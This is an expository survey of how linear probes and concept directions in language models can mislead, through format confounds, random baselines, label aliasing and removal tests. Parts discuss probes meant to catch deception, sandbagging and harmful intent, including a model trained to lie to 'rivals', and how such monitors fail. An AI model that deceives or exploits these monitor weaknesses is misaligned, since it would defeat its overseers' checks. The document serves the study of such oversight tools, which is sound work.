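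The mean-difference direction rotated by 17° to 35° between a base model and its successors, yet the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. This can happen if the activations change mainly in directions that don't affect the probe's output. The probes outperformed a text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on XSTest, but by as little as 0.03 for one model on a second collection of prompts. How much a base model's activations improve on the text alone therefore depends heavily on the test set.

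### Random data and the geometry of concepts

A dispute over a different kind of evidence shows how much depends on the choice of random baseline. Kiho Park and colleagues studied how Gemma-2B, a small Google model, arranges concepts such as "animal" and "mammal". They worked with unembedding vectors, which the model uses at its last step to score each possible next token. They first whitened these vectors, a transformation that gives the whole vocabulary equal variance in every direction:

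$$g(y) = \operatorname{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\bigl(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\bigr),$$

where $\gamma(y)$ is the vector for token $y$. They then estimated one vector for each concept from the words that belong to it. Their theory predicts that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one is perpendicular to the broad one. With $p$ for "animal" and $c$ for "mammal", $p \cdot (c - p) = 0$. It also predicts that categories such as mammal, bird and fish form the corners of a polytope, for example a triangle or a tetrahedron. Both patterns appeared in Gemma.

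In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the ICLR 2025 conference, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the animals in the original study with five nonsense categories, each containing about 100 unrelated things. They also replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. The plots looked much the same, and the researchers call the original results trivially true in high-dimensional spaces.

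The polytopes are easier to explain, because any four points that don't lie on one plane form a tetrahedron, and four points in 2,048 dimensions almost never lie on one plane. The shape alone is therefore no evidence of meaning. In the comments on *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, a reader described repeating the experiment with random tokens. These also formed polytopes, but their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals, so distances may carry information that the shape does not.

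The right angles have a less obvious cause. Whitening pushes token vectors towards being perpendicular to each other, and random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly so anyway, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Take the ideal case, in which all token vectors have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. Let $p$ be the average of any $m$ tokens and $c$ the average of any subset of them. Then

$$p \cdot c = \frac{1}{m} = p \cdot p, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \cdot (c - p) = 0.$$

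The narrower group can be any subset. The blog post illustrates this with invented categories called "bleggs" and "rubes". The argument works with averages, but the post adds the token vectors, which would make the product −2 for its group of three.

In October 2024, Park replied to the earlier version, agreeing that the first experiments lacked baselines and describing new ones. One baseline gave each concept a randomly chosen parent, and the right angles disappeared. This is expected, because if $c$ and $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between $p$ and $c - p$ is about −0.71. High dimension alone therefore doesn't produce the pattern.

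The other baseline shuffled the vectors among the tokens, which made each concept a random set of words but kept "mammal" a subset of "animal", and the right angles appeared again. Park accepted that set inclusion is enough to create them, and removed the inclusion by estimating each concept from a separate random 70% of its words. In the ideal case, the cosine for meaningless groups should then be about −0.24 if the narrower group has half as many words as the broader one. The right angles did disappear for the shuffled vectors, but remained for Gemma's real ones.

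This last control is the strongest evidence in the exchange, and the nonsense categories don't refute it. Park also objected that the critics had plotted joy and sadness without estimating a vector for joy. Park estimated both vectors and found a cosine similarity of 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random vectors. The critics acknowledged in the comments that the authors had shown them much better shuffling controls. They were still concerned that the method doesn't give opposites such as joy and sadness opposite directions, which makes it unclear how to steer a model from one to the other.

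Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the pattern is real but propose a simpler cause. They assume that words close together in a hierarchy of meanings tend to appear near each other in text. From this, they prove that the main directions of variation in word vectors should first separate broad branches, such as plants and animals, and then finer ones, such as birds and fish. They found this order in Gemma's unembedding vectors and also in word2vec, a much older method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence statistics. Finding this explanation required a comparison with a simpler system trained on the same kind of statistics. A comparison with random vectors would not have been enough, because Gemma's and word2vec's vectors both differ from random ones.

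## Experiments that change the wording or intervene on the direction

Held-out prompts and shuffled labels cannot reveal a confound that is present throughout the prompt set, such as a template shared by every harmful prompt. To detect such a confound, the researcher has to change the prompts, for example by adding harmless prompts with the same template. Even a probe that passes this test may read a direction that the model does not use. To check whether the model uses it, the researcher has to change the activations along that direction and observe whether the model's behavior changes.

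### Why more prompts do not remove a confound

If the classes differ in format as well as in the concept, the mean difference estimated from $n$ prompts per class is roughly

$$v = \delta_{\text{concept}} + \delta_{\text{format}} + e,$$

where $e$ is sampling error. More prompts shrink only $e$. They give a more precise estimate of the sum of the other two terms, but don't show how much of it is due to the concept.

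Separating the effects of harm and format on the activations requires some prompts in which the two don't coincide, such as harmful instructions or harmless questions. Suppose half of the prompts are harmful, half are questions, and 95% are either harmful questions or harmless instructions. The correlation between harm and format is then $r = 0.9$. If a regression estimates the separate effect of harm, the variance of that estimate is $1/(1-r^2)$, or about 5.3, times what it would be if harm and format were uncorrelated. An estimate from 1,000 such prompts is therefore about as precise as one from 190 prompts in which they are uncorrelated. If harm and format coincide in every prompt, no number of prompts is enough to separate their effects.

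### Three kinds of reasoning from three datasets

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked whether Qwen3-14B represents deduction, induction and abduction differently. They took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks: logic problems from LogiQA 2.0 for deduction, science questions from ARC-Challenge for induction, and αNLI for abduction. In αNLI, the model chooses the hypothesis that better explains two observations. They labeled each question with the type of reasoning its benchmark was meant to test, so the labels coincided completely with the source of the questions.

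At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe reached 100% accuracy in five-fold cross-validation. A permutation test with 5,000 shuffles gave p < 0.0002, about the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. Accuracy this high on held-out questions rules out a sampling artifact.

Sahoo and colleagues then looked for format cues. A probe trained to name the benchmark also reached 100%. This was inevitable, because only the names of the labels had changed, but it shows that nothing in the data distinguishes "this is deduction" from "this comes from LogiQA". The number of answer options is one obvious cue, since αNLI questions have two and the others have four. A classifier that used only this number reportedly scored 33.3%, which is surprisingly low, because recognising every αNLI question and guessing between the other two benchmarks would give 67%. Without αNLI, a probe still separated the other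 two benchmarks almost perfectly, so other differences also mattered.

In the main control, the researchers used regression to predict each activation from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on the remainder. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, roughly chance for three classes. They concluded that format explains the entire separation.

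That conclusion is too strong. A regression that includes the benchmark in effect predicts the average activation for that benchmark. Subtracting the prediction gives all three classes the same average, whether they originally differed in format, reasoning or both. A linear probe then has no difference between the classes that carries over to new questions, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if Qwen did represent the three kinds of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this control may remove genuine signal and suggest a milder version that subtracts only the effects of option count and response length.

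They also tested the model's behaviour by comparing its written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The intended description was the closest match in 42.5% of cases, against 33.3% by chance. They treat this difference as marginal, although with several hundred answers it is about five standard errors above chance.

Finally, they tried steering on up to 15 questions that the model had answered wrongly. They added the direction from one class average to another to the model's activations while it answered again. The model got 40.0% right, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same length. Five of the random directions did at least as well as the real one, so the p-value was 6/21, or 0.286. With 15 questions, this difference is about one question, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

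The probe's perfect performance is therefore not evidence that Qwen represents the three kinds of reasoning separately, but the controls don't show that it doesn't. Settling this would require questions that need different kinds of reasoning but share the same format.

### Harmless requests in a harmful format

Many safety studies also take their harmful prompts from one dataset and their harmless ones from another. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on such pairs of datasets, using last-token activations from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The classifiers were above 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets.

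They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Depending on the model and training set, the probes detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench.

One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of the HarmBench prompts but about 10% of the prompts in Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions. A misplaced threshold can cause some failures of this kind, but it can't explain this one, because the probe scored some harmless prompts higher than every HarmBench prompt. A more likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, while Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that relies on this difference would tend to classify harmful instructions as harmless.

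To test this kind of explanation, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous content of harmful prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". GPT-4o then paraphrased these harmless prompts to change their structure. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca. The correct answer is always "harmless" in the last two columns.

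| Model | Original prompts | Harmless content, same structure | Harmless content, new structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three-quarters of the harmless prompts that kept the original structure, but far fewer once the structure changed. Individual words also affected the probes, which wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words. On the original datasets, a naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate.

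These results show what a probe learns when harm and format coincide in its training data, but they don't show that the models fail to represent harm. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, 96.5% to 100% of the answers were correct. The models had no labelled examples from these datasets, so they are unlikely to have relied on differences in format between the datasets. A probe trained on better-matched prompts might find the information the models used to answer. Wang and colleagues paraphrased only harmless prompts, so part of the recovery in the last column may come from GPT-4o's style. The OLMo 3 experiment avoided this problem by rewording harmful test prompts too.

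Vocabulary also causes false alarms in monitors that check a text as it unfolds. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flag harmless prompts for containing sensitive biological terms. Its remedy is to train the probe to combine evidence from several parts of the text before raising an alarm. In the same paper, probes trained on base models reached an AUROC of up to 0.9885 on versions fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers, a result that keyword matching would struggle to explain.

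*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Filtering out text that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts or written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

### What an AUROC far below 0.5 means

*The Illusion of Intent* reports a much larger fall. The AUROC of its probes for malicious intent dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words.

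If the probes had lost all useful information, the AUROC would have been about 0.5. An AUROC below 0.10 means that they ranked more than 90% of malicious–benign pairs in the wrong order, so reversing their scores would give an AUROC above 0.90. The remaining text must still have differed between the classes. Suppose that keywords add 10 points to the score of every malicious prompt, while a formal style adds 3 points to every benign one. Malicious prompts then score 7 points higher than benign ones, but removing the keywords puts benign prompts 3 points ahead. The result is strong evidence that the perfect score depended on keywords, but it doesn't explain the probes' other cues.

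*The Illusion of Intent* also describes pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes had difficulty with them, but training on such pairs made probes more robust in a small pilot.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the choice of training labels can produce an AUROC below 0.5, which in studies of deception could be interpreted as a sign that the model has learned to hide the truth. In the experiments, a model plays a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one.

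Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies. In all of them, the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same, so the training data would be identical if the researcher had set out to detect the prescribed answer. The labels therefore cannot show which of the two the probe reads. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With rivals, the two labels are always opposites, and swapping the labels turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1-A$. For the same probe on rival conversations,

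$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

A probe that scores 0.08 as a truth detector is therefore also a detector of the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.92.

Jayabahu found probes of both kinds in a Llama-3.1-8B model instructed to deceive rivals. A probe trained on ally conversations with one wording of the instructions had a truth AUROC of 0.080 on rival conversations with the same wording. A probe trained on ally conversations with another wording scored 0.986 on those rival conversations. Both probes were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations with the first wording, so testing on ally conversations could not have revealed the difference.

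This also affects comparisons between conditions. Jayabahu tested 14 wordings, and a single fixed probe had an AUROC between 0.875 and 1.000 on all of them. When Jayabahu trained a new probe for each wording, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which on its own could suggest that some wordings made the model conceal the truth.

The remedy is to train probes on conversations with both allies and rivals, using the true bit as the label. Jayabahu tried this on a Gemma-2-9B model that had learned through reinforcement learning to lie to rivals every time. At the final layer, probes trained only on allies had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations, whereas probes trained on both had 1.000. The true bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. This is an XOR pattern, so a linear probe cannot recover the true bit from only the prescribed answer and who is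 asking. The activations must therefore have contained further information about the true bit.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probes trained on both groups had about twice as many examples. They may also have detected a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. There, a probe on an instructed Gemma model stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against direct copying. But no model in the harder version both lied consistently and produced an AUROC near zero, so the main result hasn't been reproduced there. The remedy also needs labelled examples of deception, which the developers of a real monitor may not have.

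### Models fine-tuned on incorrect answers

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) found separation that passed more checks. The study fine-tuned two versions of each of five open models on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. One version was trained on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. Linear probes distinguished the activations of the two versions with an AUROC of 1.000 in four models and 0.9997 in the fifth.

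With shuffled labels, the AUROCs were 0.495 to 0.500. A probe that used only answer length scored 0.487 to 0.522, and matching the answers for length lowered the original AUROC by at most 0.0032. Keeping all answers to a question on the same side of each train–test split lowered it by at most 0.0192. The probes also scored AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. So sampling, length and repeated questions don't explain the separation, and it isn't limited to one set of questions.

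Even with these checks, every "honest" activation came from one fine-tuned model and every "dishonest" activation from another, so a probe could succeed by detecting which model produced the activation. Zolfaghari tested this by fine-tuning two further versions on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest–dishonest distinction. Probes distinguished these versions with an AUROC of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onward. Fine-tuning evidently makes two models easy for a probe to tell apart even when their training data don't differ in honesty.

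Zolfaghari argues that this fingerprint is largely separate from the honesty signal because the control and honesty directions are nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of 0.02 to 0.05. But two directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular, and a different pair of fine-tuned models may well have a different fingerprint. The honesty direction could therefore have a low cosine with the control direction even if it were only a fingerprint of its own pair. A better test would be to train a probe on one honest–dishonest pair and apply it to another pair that was fine-tuned separately.

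When Zolfaghari paraphrased the questions, the probes' AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59, even when the paraphrase only substituted words. This suggests that the probes depended on the original phrasing. However, Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment, and the models in this experiment may have been fine-tuned with different settings. If their fingerprints also changed, that could be why the probes failed.

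A steering experiment didn't resolve the matter. Zolfaghari added the honesty direction to the activations of the honest versions and measured how often they answered 60 questions incorrectly. The effects were mostly small, and stronger steering didn't consistently produce more errors. In many of the examples Zolfaghari inspected, the model repeated words or fragments instead of answering, so the error rate was weak evidence about honesty.

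### What interventions can show

Suppose a model flatters the user whenever $u \cdot x$, the component of its activation $x$ along a unit vector $u$, is large enough. A researcher finds another direction, $v$, that separates flattering responses from frank ones because they differ in format. If $v$ is perpendicular to $u$, moving $x$ along $v$ doesn't change $u \cdot x$, so it doesn't affect flattery through this mechanism, however well $v$ separates the responses.

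Steering can also give a misleadingly positive result. If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 0.1, a push of 50 units along $v$ changes $u \cdot x$ by 5 units, which may be enough to change the response. If activations normally vary by only 2 units along $v$, that variation changes $u \cdot x$ by 0.2. A strong push along $v$ can therefore change behaviour even when $v$ hardly matters in normal use.

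Jayabahu's experiments show that a direction that detects the truth better can have less influence on behaviour. In an instructed Gemma model, when the true bit was 1, steering along the direction from the ally-only probe moved the rate of truthful answers to rivals between 16% and 93%. The direction from the probe trained on both groups moved it only between 37% and 52%, although that probe was much better at detecting the truth. In the Gemma model that always lied, steering along this direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested. Jayabahu applied the same steering to every conversation, so even a large effect could be a bias towards answering "0" or "1" rather than a change in honesty.

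Researchers can also test whether a direction is necessary by removing each activation's component along it. If this changes the behaviour more than removing comparable random directions does, the model probably depended on something along the direction. If the behaviour doesn't change, the model may not use the direction, or it may carry the same information elsewhere or rebuild it in later layers.

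### A necessity check for safety probes

In 2026, an independent researcher compared detection, steering and removal for refusal and sycophancy in several open models, using a mean-difference direction and a logistic regression direction for each behaviour. The directions had a held-out AUROC of at least 0.91, except for one listed at 0.49. Stronger steering produced steadily larger changes in behaviour.

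Removal was much less reliable. In a Llama-3 model, removing the mean-difference direction for sycophancy reduced the behaviour, but removing the logistic regression direction had no detectable effect. For refusal, both directions passed the removal test in one model, only one passed in another, and neither passed consistently in a third. In one case, removing a supposed refusal direction raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. Testing only detection and steering would not have revealed these failures.

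The researcher therefore proposes that a safety probe must also pass the removal test. A probe passes if the 95% confidence interval for the change in behaviour excludes zero and the change has the expected sign. Across 22 cases, the proposed procedure found a direction that passed in 17 and raised an alarm in the other five. This perfect record is weaker evidence than it appears because the researcher used the same cases to set a threshold within the procedure.

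The proposed explanation for the failures is that the mean-difference direction includes a confound. Suppose that two classes of prompts differ by 1 unit along a feature that the model uses and by 3 units in formality, which the model ignores. The mean-difference direction then points mostly towards formality. If a new prompt has 1 unit of the feature and no extra formality, removing this direction leaves 0.9 units of the feature, and the behaviour is likely to survive. But if the new prompt is also 3 units more formal, removing the direction eliminates both differences completely. The explanation therefore works best for prompts in which the feature and the confound don't occur together.

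Removing a concept can also delete other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* examined methods that try to delete sensitive concepts from a model's representations. Because these methods use a probing classifier as a stand-in for the concept, they can fail to delete it fully, and in the worst case they destroy all the information needed for the task. A change in behaviour after removal is therefore stronger evidence if the model's other abilities stay intact.

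### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

Some defences assume that safety occupies a few directions that developers can protect without affecting anything else. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models, mainly by studying changes to the weights.

Researchers took the main directions in which safety training had changed the weights as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers and kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. A subspace specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful update, but this one made both updates more effective than random subspaces of the same size did. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 53% accuracy in mathematics, compared with 50% for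 random subspaces, and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.65.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tested filtering as a defence. After fine-tuning on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, they removed the part of the update inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell, but so did accuracy in mathematics. They conclude that the subspace captures directions important for learning in general.

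For activations, they gave the models 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: mathematics problems from MATH and harmful prompts from BeaverTails and ToxiGen. For each dataset, they found the few directions that account for most of the activations' squared length. They measured the overlap between two datasets as

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\lVert Q_1^\top Q_2 \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_1, k_2)},$$

where the columns of $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of directions are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. All pairs of datasets overlapped more than random subspaces would. The two harmful datasets didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems.

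Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety alignment "is not linearly separable". Their weight experiments support the narrower claim that the subspaces they tested aren't specific to safety, but their activation experiment doesn't test separability. Suppose two classes each have variance 100 in the same ten directions and variance 0.01 in an eleventh, where their means are +1 and −1. The ten shared directions account for 99.9% of the squared length, so at a cut-off of 99% the overlap is 1. Yet the class means are 20 standard deviations apart along the eleventh direction, so a linear probe could separate the classes almost perfectly.

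According to the paper, its findings are compatible with successful steering. In a particular model, a direction can strongly affect refusal without being specific to safety or keeping its role after further training. A defence that protects a fixed subspace needs both properties, and steering a single model doesn't test for either.
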